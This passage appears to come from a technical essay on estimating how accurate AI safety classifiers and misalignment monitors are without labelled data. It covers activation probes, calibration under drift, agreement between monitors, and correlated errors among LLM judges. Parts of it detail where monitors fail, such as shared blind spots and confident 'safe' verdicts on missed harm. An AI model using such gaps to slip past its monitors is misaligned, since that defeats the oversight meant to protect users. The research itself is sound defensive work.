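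Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers that label a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe. All three are fine-tuned language models, but Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard output their verdict as text, whereas Beaver outputs a single harm score. The test data came from PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 items) and WildGuardMix (11,708), two datasets of prompts and responses with human labels. They used GPT-5-Nano to judge every item against a written policy and treated its judgments as the reference for correctness.

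Each classifier got two probes, one for its "safe" verdicts and one for its "unsafe" verdicts. A wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, and there is no reason the same internal features should reveal both mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu also show that a shared calibration can't be accurate for both kinds of verdict when their error rates differ at the same probe score. Suppose 90% of the items with a certain score were judged "safe", and 95% of those verdicts are right but only 60% of the "unsafe" ones are. A shared calibration would give every item a 91.5% chance of being right, which is 3.5 points too low for the "safe" verdicts and 31.5 points too high for the "unsafe" ones.

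The system reversed any verdict whose estimated chance of being right was below one half. Using separate probes instead of a shared one improved agreement with the judge in all 60 comparisons, across classifiers, datasets and random splits. Once the probes were separate, calibrating them separately changed average agreement by less than 0.03 percentage points, so the improvement came from letting the two probes use different features.

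On held-out items from the same datasets, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.936 to 0.961. Here AUROC is the chance that a random correct verdict gets a higher estimate than a random incorrect one. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the estimated and actual share of correct verdicts, was 0.011 to 0.014.

Sandoval and Topcu prove that if the probe's estimates are calibrated to current traffic, their mean over the "safe" verdicts equals the share of "safe" verdicts that are right, and likewise for the "unsafe" verdicts. Calibration means that 90% of the verdicts the probe gives a 90% chance of being right are right, and the same holds for every other estimate, so averaging the estimates gives the overall share. CBPE relies on the same identity but uses the classifier's own scores instead of a probe's estimates.

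The result holds only if the detector is calibrated on current traffic, which developers can't check without labels from that traffic. Sandoval and Topcu write that the identity holds "within calibration, not through drift". When their system raises a drift alarm, it requests new labels and refits the probes, but between refits developers have to assume that the probes are still calibrated.

Even without drift, the measured calibration is not good enough for rare harm. An expected calibration error of 0.011 to 0.014 guarantees only that the mean estimate is within 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points of the truth. In the million-transcript example, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point halved estimated recall. The reported error rates imply that roughly half the items in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, and at that prevalence an error of one point hardly matters.

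The probes also depend on the judge. GPT-5-Nano agreed with the human labels on 92% of PKU-SafeRLHF items and 93% of WildGuardMix items, and a probe trained on its labels predicts agreement with GPT-5-Nano, including where GPT-5-Nano is wrong. Measured against human labels instead, the corrected verdicts were better than the originals in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. They were worse in the other two, and WildGuard's agreement with the human labels on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. (WildGuard had trained on part of that dataset, which probably raised the first figure.)

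### Misses behind confident "safe" verdicts

To measure how much the activations added, Sandoval and Topcu trained a second set of probes that received only the classifier's score, with everything else unchanged. For each classifier, the table shows the share of the unsafe items it missed that each kind of probe caught.

| Classifier and dataset | Probe on internal activations | Probe on score alone |
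|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.3% | 22.4% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38.3% | 5.9% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 80.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 34.6% | 9.9% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29.1% | 3.1% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 54.6% | 44.5% |

For Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, the two classifiers that write their verdict as text, the score recovered less than a third of what the activations did. Sandoval and Topcu attribute this to missed unsafe items receiving confident "safe" verdicts, whose scores carry little signal. Beaver's score alone, by contrast, recovered more than four fifths of what its activations did.

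Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this difference. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 agreed with the judge on 86.4% of items by itself, 87.6% with corrections from the score, and 92.6% with corrections from the activations. The two kinds of correction differ by 48 points in recovered misses but by only five points in agreement with the judge.

A probe can be calibrated even if it can't distinguish misses from correct "safe" verdicts. Suppose 95% of a detector's "safe" verdicts are right, and a probe gives every one of them a 95% chance of being right. The probe is perfectly calibrated, so its mean prediction matches the share that are right. If a new attack then lowers that share to 80%, the mean will still be 95%, because the probe will give the new misses the same 95% chance. An estimate can track a rise in misses only if the method behind it can distinguish them from correct verdicts.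 Average confidence, difference of confidences, ATC and CBPE normally use only the detector's scores, which for Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard gave little indication of most misses.

The activations probably do better because the classifiers started out as general language models. Sandoval and Topcu suggest that training a model to classify safety changes its decision more than its internal representation, so a probe can still use features that don't affect the verdict. They tested this with a rule that Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver had never been trained to enforce, under which agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the response contains nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both classifiers' recall was about 12 points lower on this rule than on the rules they were trained on. The probes raised recall on both and narrowed the gap to at most 1.8 points.

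Surface wording does not explain the activation probes' advantage. Probes that used only word and character-sequence frequencies recovered 7% to 56% of the misses, at least 21.6 percentage points less than the activation probes for every classifier and dataset.

These gains still depended on labels. Sandoval and Topcu used 45% of each dataset to train the probes and 35% to calibrate them, which is about 13,000 judged items for PKU-SafeRLHF. Those items included examples of the new rule, so the test does not show that the probes would recognise a kind of harm that nobody had labelled. Developers who can access a classifier only through an interface that returns a score also can't use its activations.

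### Stable confidence, rising error

An example from outside safety shows how far a classifier's average confidence can drift from its actual accuracy. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) collected posts from eleven Telegram channels reporting on war. They trained a simple text classifier on posts from January 2026 to predict which ones readers would forward heavily, then applied it to later months without retraining. Their label-free signal was one minus the mean confidence, which is the error rate implied by that confidence.

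| Month (2026) | Error predicted from confidence | True error |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| February | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| April | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| May | 24.2% | 34.6% |

From February to May, the predicted error rose by one point while the true error rose by more than ten. February's estimate was almost exactly right by coincidence. The classifier went from underconfident in January to overconfident by March, and the true error passed the predicted error in between.

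Difference of confidences would have done worse. Mean confidence fell by only three points between January and May, so subtracting that fall from January's accuracy of 86.6% gives an estimate of 83.6%, but true accuracy in May was 65.4%. The method would have corrected for January's underconfidence, which had turned into overconfidence by May.

Shakhovska and colleagues interpret the same numbers more favourably. They report that the signal tracks the true error, with a rank correlation of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on a second series, in which a classifier trained on 2019 Reddit posts about climate predicted which posts would get high engagement up to 2023. But a rank correlation measures only how closely the rankings of two series agree, and each correlation here is based on five points. On Reddit, the predicted error rose from 24.1% to 26.8% while the true error rose from 15.3% to 34.5%.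 The signal showed that performance was getting worse but greatly understated the decline.

Among Telegram classifiers trained on 4,000 posts, the share of confident but wrong predictions rose from 1.7% in January to 10.3% in May. This happened through ordinary changes in the news, without anyone trying to mislead the classifiers. We can't infer from these results how quickly a safety classifier's confidence would become unreliable, because these classifiers were much simpler than a guard model and predicting which posts will spread is a different task from detecting deception.

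In a separate experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues paired a classifier that used the text of Reddit posts with one that used data about the author and community, then corrupted the text classifier's input. Giving more weight to whichever classifier was more confident gave a 45% error rate, no better than weighting them equally, because the text classifier remained confident as its predictions got worse. Reducing the weight of whichever classifier's inputs had drifted lowered the error rate to 31%.

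## How does agreement between monitors reveal accuracy?

Developers can run several monitors, such as a probe, a guard model and a prompted language model, on the same traffic. When two of them disagree on a transcript, developers know without a label that one is wrong. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong at a predictable rate, and developers can calculate each monitor's accuracy from how often the monitors agree.

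### Three agreement rates give three accuracies

Suppose two monitors have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, and their errors are independent of each other and of whether the transcript is harmful. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Doubling this and subtracting one leaves a simple product:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1) × (2*a*₂ − 1)

The term 2*a* − 1 is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that is wrong more often than right.

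Two monitors give one equation with two unknowns. Agreement of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits 98% and 75%. A third monitor adds one unknown and two equations, which is enough. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three pairs behave as follows:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 = 0.8 × 0.6 |
| Monitors 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 = 0.8 × 0.4 |
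| Monitors 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 = 0.6 × 0.4 |

Developers see only the agreement rates. To isolate monitor 1, they multiply the values for its two pairs and divide by the value for the pair without it. The other monitors' terms cancel:

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so monitor 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give 0.36 for monitor 2 and 0.16 for monitor 3, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

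But each square root could also be negative. Monitors with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree at the same three rates as monitors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and more traffic would never distinguish the two cases. The estimate therefore needs an assumption that the monitors are better than chance. Knowing this about one monitor is enough, because any two monitors that agree more than half the time must be either both better than chance or both worse.

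The calculation also becomes sensitive to sampling error if one monitor's accuracy is close to chance. If monitor 3's accuracy were 0.52, its agreement with monitor 1 would be 0.516. If a finite sample gave 0.521 instead, the estimate of monitor 1's accuracy would rise from 90% to 96%.

### Separate recall and false-alarm rates

These equations assume that a monitor is wrong equally often on harmful and harmless transcripts, but the detector in the million-transcript example misses 20% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones.

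Dawid and Skene solved the more general problem in 1979, for observers who label the same items with unknown error rates. Their model gives each observer a separate error rate for each class and assumes only that errors are independent given the true label. For monitors, the unknowns are the prevalence and each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate. The data are the frequencies of each combination of verdicts, such as "flagged by monitors 1 and 2 but not 3".

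| Monitors | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

At least three monitors are needed to get as many equations as unknowns. Four or more give more equations than unknowns. If no solution fits all the equations, the independence assumption is false, but a good fit would not prove it true.

Dawid and Skene fitted the model by expectation-maximisation. This procedure starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each monitor's error rates. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the chance that each item is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

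Suppose three independent monitors each have a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 100 of a million transcripts are harmful. All three monitors flag about 52 transcripts, of which 51 are harmful, so a transcript with three flags has a 98% chance of being harmful. With exactly two flags, the chance is only 11%, because harmless transcripts far outnumber harmful ones and two monitors sometimes flag the same harmless transcript by coincidence.

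Agreement can also reveal a failure that is hard to detect from the number of alarms. Each pair of these monitors jointly flags about 164 transcripts, 64 harmful and 100 harmless. If monitor 1 stopped catching anything harmful, its total alarms would barely change, but its overlap with each of the other two would fall from 164 to 100. The overlap typically varies by about 13 by chance, so a drop of 64 would stand out. The overlap between monitors 2 and 3 would stay at 164, so the drop could not be explained by harmful transcripts becoming rarer.

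However, if all three monitors started missing the same harmful transcripts, every overlap between them would drop at once. Developers would see the same drop if there were fewer harmful transcripts.

### Which group is the harmful one?

Like the simpler equations, the Dawid–Skene model has a second solution with the harmful and harmless labels swapped, because it sorts transcripts into two groups without identifying which group is harmful. The data above fit a prevalence of 0.01%, a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. They fit equally well if 99.99% of transcripts are harmful and each monitor flags 1% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones.

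In 2014, Platanios and colleagues proposed a method that finds error rates by optimisation over the observed agreement rates, relaxing some of the strong assumptions behind earlier work. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical constraints between tasks. The systems in the paper sort noun phrases into categories, with constraints such as that every cat is an animal and nothing is both a city and an animal. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one must be wrong. On four real datasets, the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

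Similar constraints could apply to safety monitors. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful, so if a cyberattack monitor flags a prompt and a general harm monitor clears it, at least one of them has made a mistake. Platanios and colleagues note that without constraints, the data would fit equally well if every inferred label were reversed and every error rate e were replaced with 1 − e. Constraints sometimes rule out this reversed solution. When they don't, the method assumes that most classifiers are better than chance.

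Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, applied the same idea to a single model. They assume that the model's input can be split into three parts, or views, that are independent given the true label, and that the model's loss is a sum with one term for each view. The loss is the penalty for a prediction, and it can depend on the probability the model assigned as well as on whether the prediction was right. Each view then acts as a separate monitor. Averaging the terms and their products over unlabelled data gives equations for how each term behaves within each class, and these equations determine the risk, which is the average loss. The method doesn't assume covariate shift or label shift, so the new data can be very different from the training data, as long as the three views are still independent given the true label.

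To handle the mirror image, Steinhardt and Liang calculate the risk under every way of assigning labels to the recovered groups and report the lowest, which they call the optimistic risk. It equals the true risk if the model is aligned with the correct labels on average. In their example, the method fails when a classifier trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 is deployed where the two labels have been swapped. Every prediction would be wrong, but the optimistic risk would be as low as before.

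Their experiment used images constructed to satisfy the assumption. For each image, they sampled three handwritten examples of the same digit and took every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 such images, then dimmed the outer pixels of new images by increasing amounts. The estimated risk stayed accurate throughout, which confirms that the algebra works when the views are independent. For an AI agent, the natural views might be its prompt, its reasoning and its actions, but these are unlikely to be independent, since the reasoning leads to the actions.

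Different kinds of harm can also break the assumption. Steinhardt and Liang point out that views can be correlated because a label has subclasses, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. Suppose half of harmful transcripts are blatant and half are subtle, and each of three monitors catches 95% of the blatant ones and 45% of the subtle ones. Each monitor's recall is then 70%. Even if the monitors are independent within each kind, they tend to succeed and fail on the same transcripts, so the three-monitor solution overestimates recall at about 86% (ignoring false alarms). In principle, the method can treat each subclass as its own class, but only if the outputs it uses distinguish the subclasses.

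### Why rare harm makes the estimate unstable

Steinhardt and Liang prove that the amount of unlabelled data their method needs grows as the rarest class becomes rarer. The million-transcript example shows why. When harm is rare, the solution for monitor 1 is close to

recall − false-alarm rate = excess of triple flags / excess of flags by both monitors 2 and 3

where "excess" means the number beyond what coincidence would produce. Monitors 2 and 3 both flag 164 transcripts. Their flag rates alone would produce about 102 by coincidence, so the excess is 62. A similar correction reduces the 52 triple flags to about 49. Dividing gives 79%, and adding the 1% false-alarm rate gives the correct recall of 80%.

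The correction of 102 is an expected number, while the actual number of harmless transcripts that both monitors flag varies by about ten from one batch to the next. That variation goes straight into the estimate:

| Harmless transcripts flagged by both monitors 2 and 3 | Estimated recall of monitor 1 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 118% |
| 90 | 95% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 110 | 69% |

The estimate is therefore rough, and sometimes impossible, even with a million transcripts and perfectly independent errors. Chance also affects how many harmful transcripts each monitor catches, but the table leaves this out. With 100,000 transcripts, only ten would be harmful, and the relative variation would be about three times as large.

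A lower false-alarm rate would help a lot. If each monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%, two independent monitors other than monitor 1 would both flag only about one harmless transcript in a million. Nearly all of the alarms those two shared would then be real, and monitor 1's recall would be close to the share of those alarms that it also flagged.

### Using continuous scores and twenty labels

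The Dawid–Skene model uses only each monitor's verdict. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduced Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), which uses the full scores and a small number of labels.

For monitors, SSME would treat each transcript as a point whose coordinates are the monitors' scores. Harmful transcripts form one cloud of points and harmless ones another, and the traffic is a mixture of the two. SSME estimates the shape of each cloud by expectation-maximisation, keeping the known labels fixed, which gives a probability of harm for every unlabelled transcript. It then draws random labels from these probabilities, calculates whatever measure the developers want, and averages over many draws. SSME doesn't assume that the monitors are independent, because it estimates how their scores vary together within each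 class.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on five yes-or-no tasks, with seven to nine classifiers for each, using 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Prevalence | 20 labels alone | Dawid–Skene | SSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 45% | 7.3 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| Toxic online comments | 11% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
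| Molecules that inhibit a SARS virus | 9% | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Death or transfer to intensive care | 6% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Return to the emergency department | 3% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Averaged over the tasks, SSME's estimates were off by 1.5 points on accuracy, 3.6 on AUROC, and 8.5 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that depends heavily on how well a classifier handles the rarer class. The closest competing methods were off by 3.4, 4.3, and 10.2. SSME's estimates improved with more classifiers. On toxic comments, the error in accuracy fell from 4.7 points with two classifiers to 2.2 with all seven.

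Dawid–Skene did worst on hospital admissions, where the classifiers were most alike, with an average correlation of 0.93. Using only the 20 labels would have worked better there. The toxicity results suggest how agreement can distort its estimates. Two of the classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 88.3% and 88.1%. Dawid–Skene estimated 84.8% for the first, which was the only one of its type in the set, and 95.3% for the second, which had two near-copies. It probably treated the near-copies' agreement as evidence that they were right. SSME's estimates, 86.5% and 91.7%, were wrong in the same directions but by less.

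Shanmugam and colleagues also tried a standard method for detecting which classifiers depend on each other, so that the model could account for those dependencies. The method marked every pair of classifiers as dependent, and the model had trouble converging.

SSME's smallest error in the table, for return visits, is also its least informative. All the classifiers for this task were 97.7% accurate because few patients came back, but their true AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60, barely better than chance (0.50). SSME's estimates of that AUROC were off by 5.9 points on average, about as much as the classifiers' advantage over chance.

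Misalignment detection would be harder than the tasks in these experiments. The lowest prevalence tested was 3%, 300 times the 0.01% in the million-transcript example. The experiments also guaranteed at least one labelled item from each class, whereas 20 transcripts drawn at random at 0.01% prevalence would almost never include a harmful one. The labelled and unlabelled items came from the same distribution, so old validation labels cannot replace labels from current traffic, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. SSME takes its initial guesses from the classifiers' average score, so a new kind of attack that every monitor scored as safe would start in the harmless cloud. Without a labelled example of the attack, it would probably stay there.

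### Disagreement between retrained copies

Training the same monitor twice with different random seeds and comparing the copies takes less work than building several different monitors. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that two such copies of an image classifier disagree about as often as each one is wrong. In one experiment, copies that differed only in their initial weights had an error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. This is surprising because the disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero, if the copies made identical errors, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same image.

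If two equally accurate monitors agree on 90% of items, the independence rule gives an estimated accuracy of 94.7% for each, while Jiang and colleagues' rule gives 90%.

The rate at which two random copies disagree provably equals their error rate, on average, if the copies are calibrated as a group. This means that of the items that 90% of copies would flag, 90% are harmful, and likewise for every other percentage. Two random copies disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the items that 90% of copies flag. If 90% of those items are harmful, a random copy wrongly clears 9% of them and wrongly flags another 9%, so its error rate is also 18%. If only half are harmful, the copies still disagree on 18%, but the error rate is 50%.

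If no copy of the monitor flags a new kind of harmful transcript, the copies never disagree on those transcripts, yet every verdict is wrong. Retraining the monitor with another seed doesn't remove a blind spot caused by a gap in the training data, because all the copies share that data.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the calibration would take labels, which is also true of confidence-based estimates. Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when developers would most want the estimate.

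In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used agreement to estimate accuracy without requiring calibration. They compared many neural networks on original and shifted data. When accuracy on the two kinds of data followed a straight line (after a standard transformation), agreement between pairs of networks usually followed nearly the same line. Developers can fit the agreement line without deployment labels, then use it to convert a network's validation accuracy into an estimate of its deployment accuracy. Where the pattern held, the average error was at most two percentage points. Accuracy did not follow a clear line for tissue images from new hospitals or wildlife photographs from new cameras, but neither did agreement, so developers would have had a warning.

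Language models are usually fine-tuned from a shared base model, which makes the fine-tuned copies more alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports tests on 450 fine-tuned copies of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their training data agreed too much on new data, so the agreement line was too high. Starting each copy with a different random output layer worked better. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score.

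| Shift | Random output layer | Different data order | Different data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia to questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Wikipedia to questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| One text-classification dataset to another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Combining several base models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families reduced the errors to between 0.6% and 6.3% across six language shifts. It beat average thresholded confidence on five of the six. This is good evidence for using monitors built on different base models, but the largest model had only 7 billion parameters and none of the tasks involved safety. The approach was also unreliable for models used without fine-tuning, which is how prompted judges work.

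Probes are an extreme case. Developers often fit them by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single best solution. Retraining on the same data with a new seed then produces the same probe, so the copies never disagree, however inaccurate they are.

Asking a prompted judge the same question several times has a similar limit, because a transcript that it misjudges every time produces no disagreement. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether variation in a model's answers reflects missing knowledge. If it does, the model should tend to get questions that need the same knowledge right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern in answers drawn independently from one model, so repeated draws may measure little more than the judge's sampling noise.

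## What if the monitors share errors?

The three-monitor calculation gives the right accuracies only if the monitors' errors are independent. Suppose all three are wrong on the same 10% of items, perhaps because their training data shares a gap. On the other 90% they behave as before, with independent errors and accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Their true overall accuracies are then nine tenths of those figures, or 81%, 72% and 63%.

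Monitors that are wrong together also agree, so every agreement rate goes up. For monitors 1 and 2, it becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.766. The other two pairs rise from 0.66 to 0.694 and from 0.62 to 0.658. The formula from the independent case then returns these estimates:

| | Accuracy before | True accuracy now | Estimated accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 90% | 81% | 90.4% |
| Monitor 2 | 80% | 72% | 82.9% |
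| Monitor 3 | 70% | 63% | 74.0% |

The monitors became seven to nine points less accurate, but their estimated accuracy rose. The agreement rates don't show this error, because three equations with three unknowns fit them exactly.

A fourth monitor gives more equations than unknowns, but the extra equations may not reveal shared errors. Suppose four monitors are each 80% accurate on nine tenths of the items and all wrong on the rest. Every pair agrees on 71.2% of items, and an accuracy of 82.6% fits all six pairs perfectly, although the true accuracy is 72%. The shared errors show up only in how often all four monitors agree, which is 47.0% instead of the 46.5% that independence predicts. A thousand items would be too few to detect that difference.

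When harm is rare, the main worry is that all the monitors miss the same harmful transcripts. Suppose a million transcripts include 100 harmful ones. Fifty of these are of a kind that no monitor flags, and each monitor independently catches 80% of the other 50, so each monitor's true recall is 40%. Monitors 2 and 3 both catch 32 harmful transcripts, and monitor 1 catches about 26 of those, or roughly 80%, so its estimated recall is double the true figure. The calculation also treats the 50 transcripts that no monitor flags as harmless, so the estimated prevalence is half the true figure.

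### How often real models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 349 language models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

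Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong.

These percentages don't carry over directly to monitors. A yes-or-no monitor has only one possible wrong answer, so two monitors that both err on a transcript always agree. For monitors, the relevant figure is how often both err on the same transcript. The usual measure is error correlation, which is calculated by scoring each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlating the two monitors' scores.

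*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

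This number can be converted into a count of independent votes. If *k* judges have errors with the same variance σ² and a mean correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

A panel of *n* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding judges with the same correlation brings *n* closer to 1/0.391, or about 2.6, but never past it.

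All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. The Dawid–Skene model's inferred labels were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%) or the best single judge (71.8%).

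Item difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the mean correlation dropped to 0.06. Annotators often disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

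Newer models also share errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and two versions of GPT-5.6, on three datasets of this type. The whole panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. All 32 models were wrong on 38 of 1,000 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one in each dataset.

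Li and colleagues warn that this clustering doesn't establish that the models share a flaw, because some items may be harder for all of them. The caution is fair, but the estimator still has a problem, because shared difficulty breaks conditional independence just as shared training data does.

None of these tasks is misalignment detection, and the errors of probes and guard models on deceptive transcripts could be more or less correlated than the errors measured here. But I don't expect the correlation to be near zero, because studies have now found correlated errors across many model families and tasks.

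### False agreement between two monitors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They define a false agreement as a false claim that both models accept. For misalignment monitors, the counterpart is a harmful transcript that both clear. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

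false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful transcripts. If their errors are independent, 4% of harmful transcripts get past both monitors. With a correlation of 0.39, the second term adds 6.2 percentage points, for a total of 10.2%. At worst, both monitors miss the same 20%, since false agreement can't exceed the lower of the two error rates.

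Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets that ranged from simple facts and popular misconceptions to the sentiment of film reviews. They compared two ways of getting a verdict from each model, using either the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true or a probe on its activations, trained on labelled claims. There was some hope that probes would share fewer errors, because two models can reach the same wrong output by different internal routes.

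They did share fewer, but not because they were more independent:

| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement, as a share of false claims | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Almost all of the improvement came from accuracy. The comparison also favours the probes, because only they had labelled training data. Gorbett and colleagues matched the thresholds so that the text outputs accepted as many claims as the probes did. At their own thresholds, the models output "Yes" so often that false agreement was 30.2%. The probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on popular misconceptions but made no difference on simple facts.

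One way to reduce shared errors is to pair models from different families, which had helped with agreement-on-the-line. Here it lowered the probes' error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With probes fitted by logistic regression, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models have different makers is a poor guide to how many errors they share. Li and colleagues likewise found that drawing nine judges from nine different providers, instead of at random, barely increased the diversity of the panel's errors.

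Gorbett and colleagues also tested agreement-based estimation directly. They used Dawid–Skene to estimate each model's error rate from unlabelled verdicts, then compared the lower estimate in each pair with the pair's measured false agreement. False agreement can't exceed the lower true error rate, so whenever it exceeds the lower estimate, that estimate must be too low. This happened in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset for text outputs, and in 51 of 78 for film reviews. The test catches only severe underestimates, so the real number of failures is probably larger.

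### Contradictions that prove a shared error

We can prove some shared errors without labels. For example, exactly one of the claims "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and we know this without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

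In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%.

On the other 4 pairs, suppose both models accept "more than" and reject "less than". Their answers are consistent but wrong. If 61 really were more than 72, the same answers would all be correct, so no statistic computed from the answers can count these shared flips. For the same reason, developers can't set a useful upper limit on false agreement without labels. They can say only that it is no higher than the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which was mostly above 50% in these experiments.

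The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the kind of mistakes the models make. For text outputs at their own thresholds, the share was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes" to everything, and correcting for it lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%, because the training made them answer consistently. A floor near zero can therefore mean either that a monitor makes few mistakes or that it makes them consistently.

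Even a low floor can be alarming, because the true error rate can be much higher. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims accepted in both models' corrected outputs were false, while the floor showed only that at least 2% to 11% were.

To apply this to misalignment detection, developers could ask a prompted judge, in separate calls, whether an agent's report is honest and whether it misleads the user. The guarantee holds only if exactly one of the two statements is true, which is doubtful for the roleplay transcripts that human labellers can't classify. The method can't be used on a probe or guard model that outputs a single harm score, because there is no second answer that could contradict the first.

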